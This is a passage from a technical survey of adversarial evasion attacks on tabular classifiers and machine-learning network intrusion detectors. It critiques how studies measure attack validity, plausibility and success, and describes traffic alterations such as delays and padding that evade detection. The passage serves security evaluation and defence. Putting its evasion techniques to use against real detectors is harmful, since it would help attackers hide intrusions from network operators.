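He and colleagues concluded that attacks face a trade-off between success and imperceptibility, partly because successful examples had generally moved further from the original records than unsuccessful ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks. On every dataset, the success rates of FGSM, PGD and DeepFool were within three percentage points of each model's original accuracy, probably because these attacks reversed almost every prediction, whether it was right or wrong. Their "unsuccessful" examples would then be mostly records that the model had misclassified before the attack and classified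 correctly after it. Such records tend to lie near the decision boundary, so a small change is enough to reverse the prediction.

*TabAttackBench*, by some of the same researchers, covered 11 datasets and four models, two of them transformers. It tested FGSM, PGD, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, with random noise for comparison. The outlier rates varied greatly between attacks and datasets:

| Dataset | FGSM, PGD and BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
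|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | about 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |

On the breast cancer data, even Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool had rates of 67% to 93%, so neither attack reliably produces ordinary-looking records.

The meaning of these rates is unclear because the text of *TabAttackBench* describes deviation as the distance from the dataset, but the formula measures the distance between the altered record and its original. These two distances can disagree, since a large edit can bring an unusual record closer to the average, and a tiny edit to an outlier leaves it an outlier.

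Some other results contain invalid values or conflict with the stated settings. PGD changed about 50% of the one-hot columns in the datasets with categories. Changing a category alters exactly two columns, so replacing all eight categories in an Adult record would alter only 16 of its 99 one-hot columns, or 16%. Most of the altered columns must therefore hold values that don't represent a category. Some distances are also larger than the stated settings allow. With five features and a limit of 0.3 on the change to each, the L2 distance can't exceed 0.3 × √5, or 0.67, but the benchmark lists 1.27 for PGD against logistic regression on a five-feature speech dataset.

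The benchmark puts the four measures on similar scales and combines them in a harmonic mean, where lower scores mean less perceptible changes. DeepFool had the best balance of success and imperceptibility on this combined score. But the smallest value has the most influence, as with the vulnerability score in the previous section, and here the smallest value is the most favourable. A record that scores 0.6 on three measures and 0.01 on the fourth gets about 0.04, while a record that scores 0.1 on all four gets 0.1. The first record looks better despite doing much worse on three measures, so separate results for each measure are safer than the combined score.

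Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. He and colleagues report a sensitivity of 2.49 for FGSM with a limit of 0.3 against logistic regression on the Adult data, while *TabAttackBench* reports 0.13 for the same setup. The two studies prepared the data differently and may have averaged over different numbers of columns.

### Changes that follow learned dependencies

Other researchers try to keep records plausible during the attack instead of measuring closeness afterwards. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a record can be statistically likely and still make no sense, because many measures ignore dependencies between features. For example, a change in income should affect a person's tax bracket.

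The LCSA attack first trains a set of neural networks to predict each feature from the features it seems to depend on. When the attack changes one feature, it adjusts the dependent ones by the predicted amount. In one of the artificial datasets, x₂ is about 2x₁ and x₃ is about x₂ + 0.5x₁, so raising x₁ by 0.1 should raise x₂ by 0.2 and x₃ by 0.25. The attack can also change a dependent feature further, but a second budget limits how much less likely the whole record may become under the learned model.

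Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA and six other attacks on five real datasets and five models, with two kinds of distance limit, for 50 settings in total. They counted invalid examples as correctly classified. Model accuracy was lowest under LCSA in 45 settings. Four of those were ties on CTU, a network dataset, where no attack changed the accuracy of two models. On a phishing dataset, LCSA reduced one model's accuracy from 93.6% to 2.1%, while the next best attack reduced it to 11.3%. All the attacks had to stay within the likelihood budget, which probably favoured LCSA because it was designed to do so.

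The artificial datasets are a better test of plausibility, because Zhou and colleagues knew the equations behind them and could measure how far each altered record departed from those equations. On the dataset above, LCSA reduced accuracy to 13.9% with an average error of 0.14. CAPGD, a version of PGD for tables, reduced accuracy further, to 8.3%, but its error was 1.59.

An attack can succeed even when the learned dependencies are wrong. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately reversed some of them on another artificial dataset, the error rose from 0.08 to 9.2, but the attack still kept accuracy below 35%.

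They also trained an Isolation Forest on benign records only and ran it on the successful adversarial examples. This outlier detector flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. On the phishing data, it flagged 19.4% of LCSA's examples, compared with 32.7% to 85.6% for the other attacks. On CTU, it flagged 52.9% of LCSA's. A detector trained only on benign records may also flag many unaltered attacks, so a tester needs that rate too before concluding that the edits made these records look strange.

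Another weakness of learned dependencies for network flows is that they are approximate. A neural network can learn roughly how total bytes depend on packet count and mean packet size, but an extractor calculates the total exactly. A record may therefore be very likely under the model even if its total bytes don't quite equal packet count times mean packet size.

### Real attacks that lie far from the data

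Distance can also make a real attack look implausible. Suppose the attacker sends the same 12 SSH packets over 45 seconds instead of 3. The duration alone moves by 42 / 60, or 0.7, about 48 times the gap to the nearest real flow in the earlier example. The packets still carry the same password guesses, and the attacker only had to wait. Verkerken and colleagues found that a tiny change on the attacker's machine can greatly alter the features.

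A large distance may therefore mean only that nobody recorded this version of the attack. This is most likely when the reference set contains only one class and a single tool produced every record, as with the password guessing in CICIDS2017.

A tester can estimate how often this happens by leaving one tool or type of attack out of the reference set and measuring how far its real flows are from the remaining records. Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary records but only 40% of the omitted attack's flows. It would wrongly reject the other 60%, so for unfamiliar attacks, failing the distance test would be weak evidence that an attacker could not produce the record.

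### Records that no longer represent the attack

Even a record that passes the distance test may no longer describe an attack. In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular feature-space attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the resulting misclassifications may come from distorting the traffic classes rather than from real weaknesses in the detector. They present their results as an initial warning and advise extreme caution in drawing lessons about robustness and defence from such attacks.

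Suppose an adversarial attack changes the rate in a flood record from 10,000 packets per second to 20 and adjusts every related feature to match. The new record may be valid and very close to records of ordinary web browsing. But 20 packets per second would not overwhelm most servers, so a detector that classifies the record as benign is probably right. The record is still labeled as an attack, so the tester would count that classification as a successful evasion.

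A record can resemble real records and still have features that contradict each other. According to Espindola and colleagues, *Similarity Is Not Enough* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2026) shows that misclassification can occur alongside contradictions among traffic features. Espindola and colleagues' own results fit this, since almost all their successful evasions that changed volume features broke a relation between features.

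Comparing the size of the edit with the distance from the original attack to the nearest benign record can suggest class distortion. If the edit covers most of that distance, the record may have actually become benign, besides being labeled benign by the detector. A large edit is grounds for suspicion but does not prove distortion, because some attacks resemble normal use. For example, an attacker guessing passwords slowly may produce almost the same record as a legitimate user mistyping a password.

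## Discarding, repairing or searching for valid records

A tester can use a list of rules in three ways. The simplest is to let an attack edit records freely and then discard the ones that break a rule. The tester can also repair the invalid records, or build the rules into the attack so that it searches for evasions only among valid records.

Suppose an attack has raised the SSH flow's total from 1,800 to 2,400 bytes and left the mean packet size at 150. A tester who discards invalid records removes this one and counts the attack as a failure. A tester who repairs records can change the mean to 200 bytes and the rate to 800 bytes per second. Restoring the total to 1,800 would also make the record valid, but it would undo the attack. In a constrained search, the attack recalculates the mean and the rate for each new total, so it tests only consistent records on the classifier.

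### What discarding measures

Discarding is a sound way to check whether particular examples are valid, but it is a poor way to measure how easy a classifier is to fool, because the attack does not apply the validity rules when it selects edits. Many attacks stop at the first record that fools the model. If that record is invalid, discarding it leaves no adversarial example, even if a slightly different edit would have produced a valid record that also fooled the model.

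Ben-Tov and colleagues ran attacks on neural networks with and without repair, using rules learned by Valiant's algorithm. The table gives the percentage of test records that ended up both valid and misclassified. The last two columns are for their own attack, which they designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | PGD, invalid records discarded | PGD, repaired | Attack for tables, invalid records discarded | Attack for tables, repaired |
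|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 3.3% | 67.1% | 77.7% | 87.6% |
| Adult (income) | 24.5% | 51.2% | 79.9% | 83.2% |
| Bank marketing | 54.3% | 26.9% | 68.2% | 87.8% |

A tester who ran PGD on the phishing model and discarded the invalid records would report 3.3% and might call the model safe. The PGD result for the bank data is the reverse. This is odd because repair should not change a record that is already valid. The two runs probably differed in some other setting.

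Grini and colleagues interpret the drop in attack success after filtering as a sign that the rules make models more robust. They also attacked a convolutional network directly, and PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced no valid examples. They suggest that complex models resist constrained changes because their decision boundaries are more intricate. But none of these attacks used the rules, so the result may only mean that the attacks were unsuited to the task.

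### Repairing records with CaFA

CaFA, built by Ben-Tov and colleagues, first mines rules from the training data, as described earlier. It then attacks the model with TabPGD, a version of PGD that scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features and switches categories as a unit. In the main experiments, no numerical feature could move by more than a thirtieth of its range. To change fewer features, an optional stage reruns the attack many times, each time freezing the feature that contributed least.

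In the last stage, CaFA repairs the altered record by giving it and the rules to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver may change at most half of the features, starting with those that appear in the fewest rules. CaFA searches for the smallest number of features that makes a repair possible, because every extra change risks undoing the evasion.

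Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on phishing, bank and income data with 10 to 13 features. For the basic neural networks and the mined denial constraints, the results before and after repair were:

| Dataset | Misclassified | Valid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99.8% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 88.5% | 19.3% → 67.0% |
| Bank marketing | 77.1% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 56.7% | 9.9% → 28.4% |
| Adult (income) | 86.6% → 72.6% | 16.7% → 54.0% | 16.3% → 32.5% |

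Repair more than tripled the share of valid evasions on the phishing data, but it also returned about a fifth of all the records to the correct class. On the other two datasets, over 40% of the records were still invalid after repair because the solver found no solution within its limits.

Freezing features made the phishing records easier to repair but didn't improve the final result. Before repair, 49.6% were valid, compared with 19.4% without freezing. After repair, 58.5% were both valid and misclassified, compared with 67.0% without freezing.

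CaFA did better than two earlier attacks that account for rules. C-PGD, which extends PGD with a penalty for breaking rules, reached 3.4% on phishing, 10.9% on bank and 25.4% on income. MOEVA, an evolutionary search, reached 43.5%, 8.8% and 20.5% on the same datasets.

These percentages are shares of all test records, including those the model misclassified before any attack (5.3% of the phishing data and 13.9% of the income data). The mined rules reject 4.6% of genuine records in the phishing data and 15.3% in the income data, so some repairs correct rule violations that no attack caused.

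### Updating dependent features with FENCE

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, keep the record consistent throughout the attack. They group features that depend on one another into families and choose one representative for each family, such as the number of packets sent. Each round of the attack then works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for every changeable feature and pick the feature with the largest value.
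2. If that feature depends on no others, move it and pull the record back inside the distance limit.
3. If it belongs to a family, move the representative and recalculate the rest of the family from it.
4. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the change to the representative and recalculate the family again.

The attack stops when the classifier gives the wanted answer or the rounds run out.

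For example, suppose a host has made three connections on one port, of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 bytes. The total is 3,000, the mean 1,000, the minimum 500 and the maximum 1,500. If the attack adds a connection of 2,600 bytes, the total becomes 5,600, the mean 1,400 and the maximum 2,600, while the minimum stays at 500.

Chernikova and Oprea compared this method with repair on a company's private dataset of internet domains. The dataset has 89 features, of which the attack could change 31. Their neural network had correctly flagged 412 malicious domains. At the largest distance they allowed, the success rates on these 412 were:

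| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3% |
| FENCE with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit | 79% |
| Features chosen at random | 91.7% |
| Features and size of change chosen at random | 57% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ignoring the rules | about 98%, but the examples were infeasible |
| Carlini-Wagner, repaired afterwards | 2 of 412, or about 0.5% |

FENCE fooled the classifier almost every time, changing only about four features per record. A tester who used Carlini-Wagner and discarded the infeasible examples would have concluded that the classifier was practically impossible to fool, and repairing those examples would barely have changed that conclusion. Repair worked fairly well in CaFA but failed here, probably because Carlini-Wagner changed nearly every feature, so recalculating the dependent ones overwrote much of what had fooled the model.

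Whether an example counts as "feasible" still depends on the list of rules. In one Carlini-Wagner example, a single machine made 233.56 connections to a domain, but the average per machine was 59.94. Chernikova and Oprea give 233.56 as the correct average, although the number of connections must be whole. One of FENCE's own examples raises a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that this change is costly and note that a tester can hold the feature constant.

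FENCE also attacked a classifier of botnet traffic, which comes from infected machines under an attacker's control. The data came from CTU-13, a public collection recorded at a Czech university. Each record summarises a host's traffic on 17 ports in 756 features, of which the attack can change 432. Before the attacks, the classifier detected 397 of 407 malicious records. FENCE's success rate reached 99%, while the random attacks did poorly.

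One successful example needed only 12 additional TCP connections, each with 87 packets and 112,404 bytes. Those totals are consistent with packets of 1,292 bytes each. However, the destination sends nothing back, and an ordinary TCP connection needs a reply before it can carry data. Replies would change more features, so the classifier's output might also change.

### Penalties and evolutionary search

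Updating families requires a hand-written procedure for each kind of dependency. Another approach is to write the rules in a general language and have the attack measure how badly a record breaks them. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced this approach after its first attempt failed. That attempt ran PGD and then used a solver to look for a nearby valid record.

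Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use the same language. A rule compares two expressions, for instance with = or ≤, or requires a feature to take one of several values. "And" and "or" join rules together. An expression can contain constants, features, the features' original values and the four arithmetic operations. This covers rules such as:

- total = packets × mean
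- packets ≥ original packets
- links = 0 or slashes > 0, which means that a page with links must also have slashes

Each rule then becomes a penalty function, which is 0 if the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. For an equality, the residual from the section on relations between features would serve. The attack tries to maximise

loss(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

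where h is the model, y is the correct label and the ωᵢ are the rules. Suppose one edit gives a loss of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.6, while another gives a loss of 1.7 and no penalty. The second scores higher, at 1.7 against 1.4. But if the first edit's loss were 2.5, it would score 1.9 and win despite being invalid. A penalty therefore discourages invalid records without ruling them out, and the tester still has to check the final record. The units matter too, because a penalty measured in bytes could easily swamp the loss.

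The original penalty attack, C-PGD, hardly worked. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, it never lowered accuracy by more than 4.9 percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues made four changes and called the result CAPGD:

- The attack halves its step size when progress stalls.
- Each step carries over part of the previous one.
- The attack runs from a random starting point as well as from the original record.
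- After every step, it recalculates any feature that a rule defines by a formula.

CAPGD found valid evasions for 6,597 records on which C-PGD and LowProFool both failed. C-PGD succeeded on 132 records and LowProFool on three, and CAPGD also succeeded on all of those.

The recalculation helped the attack only on the loan data, where it lowered one model's accuracy under attack from 30.4% to 6.3%. Many rules in the phishing data are inequalities or conditions, such as a hostname being no longer than the whole address, and the recalculation step does not enforce rules of this kind.

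The full method, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs CAPGD first because it is fast. Any record on which CAPGD fails goes to MOEVA, which keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. MOEVA needs no gradient, so it can work with rules and models on which gradient attacks fail. A record counts as a success only if it satisfies the rules, fools the model and stays within the distance limit.

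Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five neural networks and four datasets, covering phishing, loans, survival in intensive care and the CTU botnet data. They attacked only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing pages or botnet traffic. The table shows the percentage of that class that the model still classified correctly, for some of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

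| Dataset and model | Before | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnets, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Botnets, RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Botnets, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

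CAA was the most effective attack, or tied for first, in every combination except loans with STG, where a slower graph-based search reached 53.0%. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, but slightly slower on the botnet data because its gradient stage found nothing.

The botnet results show why testing with a single attack is not enough. A tester who ran only CAPGD would have concluded that all five models were robust, including TabNet, which MOEVA fooled every time. MOEVA's results also depend on how long it runs. RLN detected 94.0% of the botnet records after 100 rounds of search, but practically none after 1,000. TabTransformer remained robust after 1,000 rounds, although a longer search or a different attack might succeed. Chernikova and Oprea's gradient-guided attack was very successful on the same 756 features, but with a different model and distance limit.

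### Choosing between models

Ignoring the rules can also lead a tester to choose the wrong model. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 trained models on the same four datasets and a fifth dataset of malicious software. For models with standard training, it found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored the rules and robustness to attacks that followed them.

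They also found that ignoring the rules leads to overestimating robustness, whereas Grini and colleagues argue that it exaggerates vulnerability. The difference probably comes from how each group counts invalid records that fool the model. When an attack ignores the rules, counting these records as successes makes the model look weak, while counting them as failures, as in CAA, makes it look strong.

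Without special training, the five malware detection models kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under attack, and *TabularBench* describes them as completely robust. That description is too strong given the botnet results. Each malware record has 24,222 features, and most of them appear in every rule, so the attack may have missed valid evasions.

### How 80% invalid and 95% successful can both be true

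*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* reported success rates above 95% on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 with an attack that followed its rules. Grini and colleagues' invalid rate of up to 80.3% also comes from a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. These figures are compatible because the success rate measures the share of records for which the attack finds an evasion, while the invalid rate measures the share of evasions that are invalid. Suppose each of 100 malicious records has ten possible edits that fool the model, eight of them invalid. Then 80% of the evasions are invalid, but an attack that follows the rules can still succeed on all 100 records, because each needs only one valid edit.

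The rule-following attack in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* is a version of JSMA. It picks an influential feature, changes it, and then adjusts the protocol if necessary. For example, if the attack changes a UDP record's service to FTP, which uses TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that doesn't occur with TCP to 0.

The paper states which records its success rates cover. One NSL-KDD model was tested on 11,272 records, of which 4,856 were benign and 6,416 malicious. The model had misclassified 2,532 of the malicious records as benign before any changes were made, so the adversarial attack was run on the other 3,884. It succeeded on 99% or 100% of these in each of four attack categories and changed about four features on average.

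However, the rules were loose, because they allowed a feature to occur with a protocol if at least one training record contained both. This left 112 of the 123 input columns available to TCP records. The rules also didn't require related rates to be consistent with each other. In nearly every example, the attack changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because IRC records in the data were mostly benign. Password guesses meant for an SSH server would achieve nothing against an IRC server. The paper didn't check whether the altered records still described working attacks, and acknowledges that this is difficult. The 95% is therefore good evidence that the models can misclassify records that obey these protocol rules, but weak evidence that an attacker could produce such records.

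### What to count and report

The tester should start with the records that the classifier detects before any alteration, and keep that number as the denominator for success. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the attack returns one altered version of each. Of these, 800 evade detection, and 200 of the 800 are valid. Another 100 are valid but don't evade. The tester should report three percentages:

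| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity among all generated records | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Validity among successful evasions | 200 / 800 | 25% |
| Valid success over all initially detected records | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

The main result is the 20%. Reporting 80% would count 600 invalid records as successes. Discarding the invalid records first would give 67%, but that rate covers only the 300 records that stayed valid.

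Published figures often need converting before they can be compared. In the loan example above, CAA reduced STG's accuracy on the attacked class from 66.4% to 53.6%. That drop of 12.8 percentage points is about 19% of the original 66.4%, so the attack's success rate was about 19%. Subtracting the final accuracy from 100% would give 46.4%, which wrongly includes examples the model had misclassified before the attack.

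If the tester repairs the records, they have to run them through the classifier again. Suppose the solver can repair 450 of the 600 invalid evasions, but only 250 of the repaired records still evade detection. Valid success rises from 20% to 45%. A tester who assumed every repaired record still evaded detection would report 65%. The repair may also have changed a feature the attacker can't control or moved the record outside the perturbation budget, so the tester needs to repeat those checks too.

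## Turning a changed feature vector into network traffic

A search that keeps every record valid produces a row of numbers, but an attacker has to send packets. Sometimes no set of packets has the required statistics, as with the earlier flow whose mean of 580 bytes was too high for its minimum and maximum. In other cases the packets are possible but break the protocol. elShehaby and Matrawy note that a destination immediately discards packets with faulty headers. Even if the server accepts every packet, the attack may not work.

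### Several ways to reach 2,400 bytes

Suppose a feature-space attack raises the SSH flow's total from 1,800 to 2,400 bytes, its mean packet size from 150 to 200 and its rate from 600 to 800 bytes per second. It leaves everything else unchanged. The client now has to send 600 more bytes in the same 3 seconds. Here are three ways to do that, all with a total of 2,400 bytes:

| Plan | Packets | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Standard deviation |
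|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flow (1,800 bytes) | 12 | 150 | 40 | 600 | about 137 |
| Add 50 bytes to every packet | 12 | 200 | 90 | 650 | about 137 |
| Add 60 bytes to each of the ten middle packets | 12 | 200 | 40 | 600 | about 126 |
| Add four packets of 150 bytes | 16 | 150 | 40 | 600 | about 119 |

The target total doesn't determine the rest of the vector, and none of these plans produces the attack's target record, which has a mean of 200, a minimum of 40, a maximum of 600 and a standard deviation of 137. The client could match that record by lengthening five of the middle packets by 1 byte and the other five by 119. A tester can find matching packets by hand for five or six statistics, but not for everything CICFlowMeter computes.

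SSH also restricts the choice because it pads each encrypted message to a whole number of blocks of at least 8 bytes, so a client can lengthen a message by 48 or 56 bytes but not by 50. And if the sizes include headers, the 40-byte packet is probably a bare acknowledgement, because the IP and TCP headers alone take up 40 bytes. Adding 50 bytes to it would mean sending data when the client had none to send.

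The attacker also has only partial control over packet sizes. Zaro lets the attack change them, but TCP treats data as a continuous stream, and the protocol software sets the packet boundaries. A program that writes 50 extra bytes may therefore produce a longer packet or an additional one.

Even if the client could carry out one of these plans exactly, the statistics wouldn't show whether the server still receives the same password guesses.

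### Conditions on the altered object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize this difficulty in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Feature extraction is a function φ that maps an original object z to its feature vector x = φ(z). A feature-space attack finds a change δ for which x + δ fools the classifier. The attacker must then find an object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

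An attacker can follow the gradient back through the model to the pixels of a photograph, but not to the packets in a flow, because the flow extractor counts packets, takes minimums and maximums, and closes flows at time limits. A short delay might barely change the features, or it might split one flow into two. The attacker therefore has to try changes to the traffic and extract the features again after each one.

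Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone designing a problem-space attack should state four kinds of constraint:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make to the object. An SSH client can delay its own messages, but it can't edit the server's replies.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass. For password guessing, one test could be that the server receives the same guesses.
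- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine, usually to a person who inspects it. In a NIDS test, this mostly concerns automated checks.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the alteration survives any processing, other than machine learning, that the object may go through. A firewall that drops malformed packets could remove an alteration before the NIDS sees it.

They compare published attacks on images, audio, text, documents and software, but none on network traffic, so applying the constraints to a NIDS takes some interpretation.

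Satisfying the constraints usually changes features that the attack didn't mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η is the side effect. In the SSH flow, δ is the increase in the total, the mean and the rate. Adding 50 bytes to every packet also raises the minimum and the maximum by 50, and those two increases are η. Adding 60 bytes to the middle packets leaves both unchanged but lowers the standard deviation by about 11. If a decision tree flags flows whose largest packet exceeds 620 bytes, the first plan could fail where the second succeeds.

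Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack. They can't help if the feature-space attack has already found the most benign-looking vector that its constraints allow. In either case, the tester has to classify the vector that the extractor produces from the traffic, because the classifier's output for that vector may differ from its output for x + δ.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the matching constraints. They also prove that a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker knows how to produce every permitted change in the features. This condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but not for network flows.

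The first result holds only if the feature-space constraints allow every feature vector that real traffic can produce. A small perturbation budget excludes some of these vectors. For example, guessing passwords a hundred times more slowly may produce a vector far outside the budget and still evade detection. A tester who finds no adversarial vector within the budget therefore hasn't ruled out an attack with real packets.

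Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach by inserting code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, where it never runs. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, a linear classifier detected 5,330 and a hardened version detected 4,108. Excluding apps on which the code-editing software crashed, the attack fooled each classifier on every app it had detected.

The attack had to change more features to fool the hardened classifier than the ordinary one, but the altered apps were about the same size and complexity in both cases. The number of changed features therefore overstated the protection. The same could happen with network flows, where one long delay changes the duration, the rate and the statistics on gaps between packets.

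### Altered traffic against Kitsune

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, carried out an early evaluation with altered traffic. Their attacker sees neither the classifier nor its answers, and the attack avoids the need for an exact inverse by working in two steps:

1. A generative neural network produces target vectors that are close to the malicious ones but that a substitute model classifies as benign.
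2. A search tries many altered versions of the traffic and keeps the one whose extracted features come closest to the targets.

The targets don't have to correspond to any real traffic. The search could delay the original packets and insert extra ones, but it couldn't delete or reorder the originals. Under the larger of two budgets, the modified traffic could contain up to 50% more packets than the original and last up to five times as long.

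The main target was Kitsune, a NIDS that uses a group of autoencoders to score individual packets from statistics of recent traffic. Han and colleagues used six sets of attack traffic, three of them from CICIDS2017. The table shows how much the number of detected malicious packets fell under the larger budget, for an attacker who knew Kitsune's features and one who knew none of them.

| Traffic | Features known | Features unknown |
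|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending odd inputs to find faults) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Flood using the SSDP protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 33.1% |

These are percentages of packets, not of attacks. In the password-guessing traffic, the detector still flagged more than a quarter as many malicious packets as before, and a single alert may be enough for an operator to find the attacker. An operator could therefore still notice every guessing session, even with the 71.8% figure.

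The results for Kitsune also don't hold for systems that classify flows. When Han and colleagues gave Kitsune's classifier features from CICFlowMeter instead, the figure for the botnet traffic dropped from 99.4% to 38.9%. The figure ranged from 30.8% to 84.6% across six classifiers with those flow features.

Han and colleagues' defence starts by running the attack and measuring how far it pushes each feature towards the targets. The defender then removes the 20% of features that are easiest to manipulate and retrains the model. They report that this reduced the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases, while the F1 score changed by no more than 5%. But they used the same attack to choose which features to remove and to test the defence, so the result is weaker evidence that the defence works against other attacks.

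Retraining the model on adversarial vectors helped much less, and inconsistently. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) also question how well training on feature-space examples prepares a NIDS for altered traffic. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, they apply feature-space and problem-space attacks to denial-of-service traffic from a test network, then call for more basic research on protection against problem-space attacks.

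### Whether the altered attacks still worked

elShehaby and Matrawy criticise problem-space studies of NIDS for not evaluating whether the altered traffic is still harmful. Han and colleagues did check, by replaying the original and altered traffic in a test network. They compared the final effect of each attack, the number of malicious actions and the time taken.

The botnet scan made 8,500 scans and found eight open devices both before and after alteration, but the altered version took 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8. The altered port scan found the same three open ports as the original, in 27 seconds instead of 6.6. This is good evidence that both scans still worked after alteration.

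The other evidence is less complete. Han and colleagues state that the effect stayed the same in all cases, but they report in the appendix that they couldn't measure it for fuzzing, the SSDP flood or password guessing. For password guessing, they argue that the outcome must be the same because the altered traffic contains all 60 original attempts. That is reasonable if the server processes all 60, but a server that closes slow connections might not process them all.

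It is harder to tell whether the flood still works, because its bandwidth fell by 39%. Han and colleagues count its function as preserved because the slowdown stayed within the attacker's time budget. But a flood works by overwhelming its target, and a server that fails under the original traffic may keep running under 61% of it. The 78.5% in the table may therefore include traffic that no longer works as an attack.

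### Delays and padding in Modbus traffic

In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues altered packets in recorded Modbus TCP traffic. Industrial control systems use this protocol to read and set values on equipment such as motors and valves. The recordings came from a simulated electrical substation in which the attacker controlled a device outside the industrial network, an operator's control station inside it, or a piece of field equipment.

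Galli and colleagues tried five alterations: random delays, longer fixed delays, padding on half of the malicious packets, padding on all of them, and delays combined with padding. They extracted flows from the altered recordings and tested three tree-based classifiers for each attacker position. The detection rate fell below 0.5 in 31 of the 45 combinations of alteration, classifier and attacker position.

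The attacker's position mattered. Delays alone hardly affected detection of the outside device, which stayed above 0.99, but the longer delays cut detection of the field equipment to 0.02 or less. Galli and colleagues suggest that traffic from outside already varies in its timing, whereas traffic inside the industrial network is very regular.

Combining two alterations could also work worse than using one. These are the detection rates for the operator's control station:

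| Classifier | Unaltered | Longer delays | Padding on all packets | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.844 | 0.271 | 0.690 | 0.779 |
| Random forest | 0.830 | 0.216 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.781 | 0.183 | 0.418 | 0.196 |

For the first two classifiers, padding undid most of the benefit of the delays. A tester who tried only delays and padding together would have judged these models robust. elShehaby and Matrawy similarly warn that changes made without knowledge of the model can make malicious traffic easier to detect.

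The gradient-boosting model missed about 22% of the malicious flows from the control station before any alteration, so a detection rate below 0.5 doesn't mean that the alteration hid more than half of the flows the model would have caught.

Galli and colleagues used rules to preserve the traffic's function. They kept the packets in order and every request before its response, left the commands and register values unchanged, corrected the length fields, kept messages within the maximum size, and discarded malformed ones. They don't report sending the altered messages to a device. That test would be useful because correcting the length of a padded reply can make it appear to contain more data than the client requested, and a strict client could reject it.

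Han and colleagues therefore have direct evidence that some of their attacks still function, while Galli and colleagues argue from the protocol that all of theirs do.

### What editing a stored capture leaves out

A stored capture records how each side responded to the other, but editing one side's packets doesn't change the other side's recorded responses. If a tester adds 600 bytes to the SSH client's packets, the server's recorded acknowledgements still confirm only the original data. A real server would acknowledge the extra bytes, and if it sent additional packets to do so, the packet count and the gaps between packets in the backward direction would change.

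Delays cause a similar problem. If a client sends a request at 0 milliseconds, the reply might arrive at 10 milliseconds. If the tester moves the request to 9 milliseconds without moving the reply, the server appears to answer in 1 millisecond. On a live network, the reply would arrive at about 19 milliseconds. Galli and colleagues copied legitimate packets unchanged, and their longer delays moved each malicious packet close to the next packet in the recording. Where that next packet was a reply, the device sending it would appear to respond unrealistically fast.

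A live attacker also doesn't know when the next packet will come. Modbus devices exchange messages on a regular schedule, so an attacker could make a good guess, but most traffic is less predictable. Moving packets earlier is even harder to justify, because a client can't respond to a message it hasn't received.

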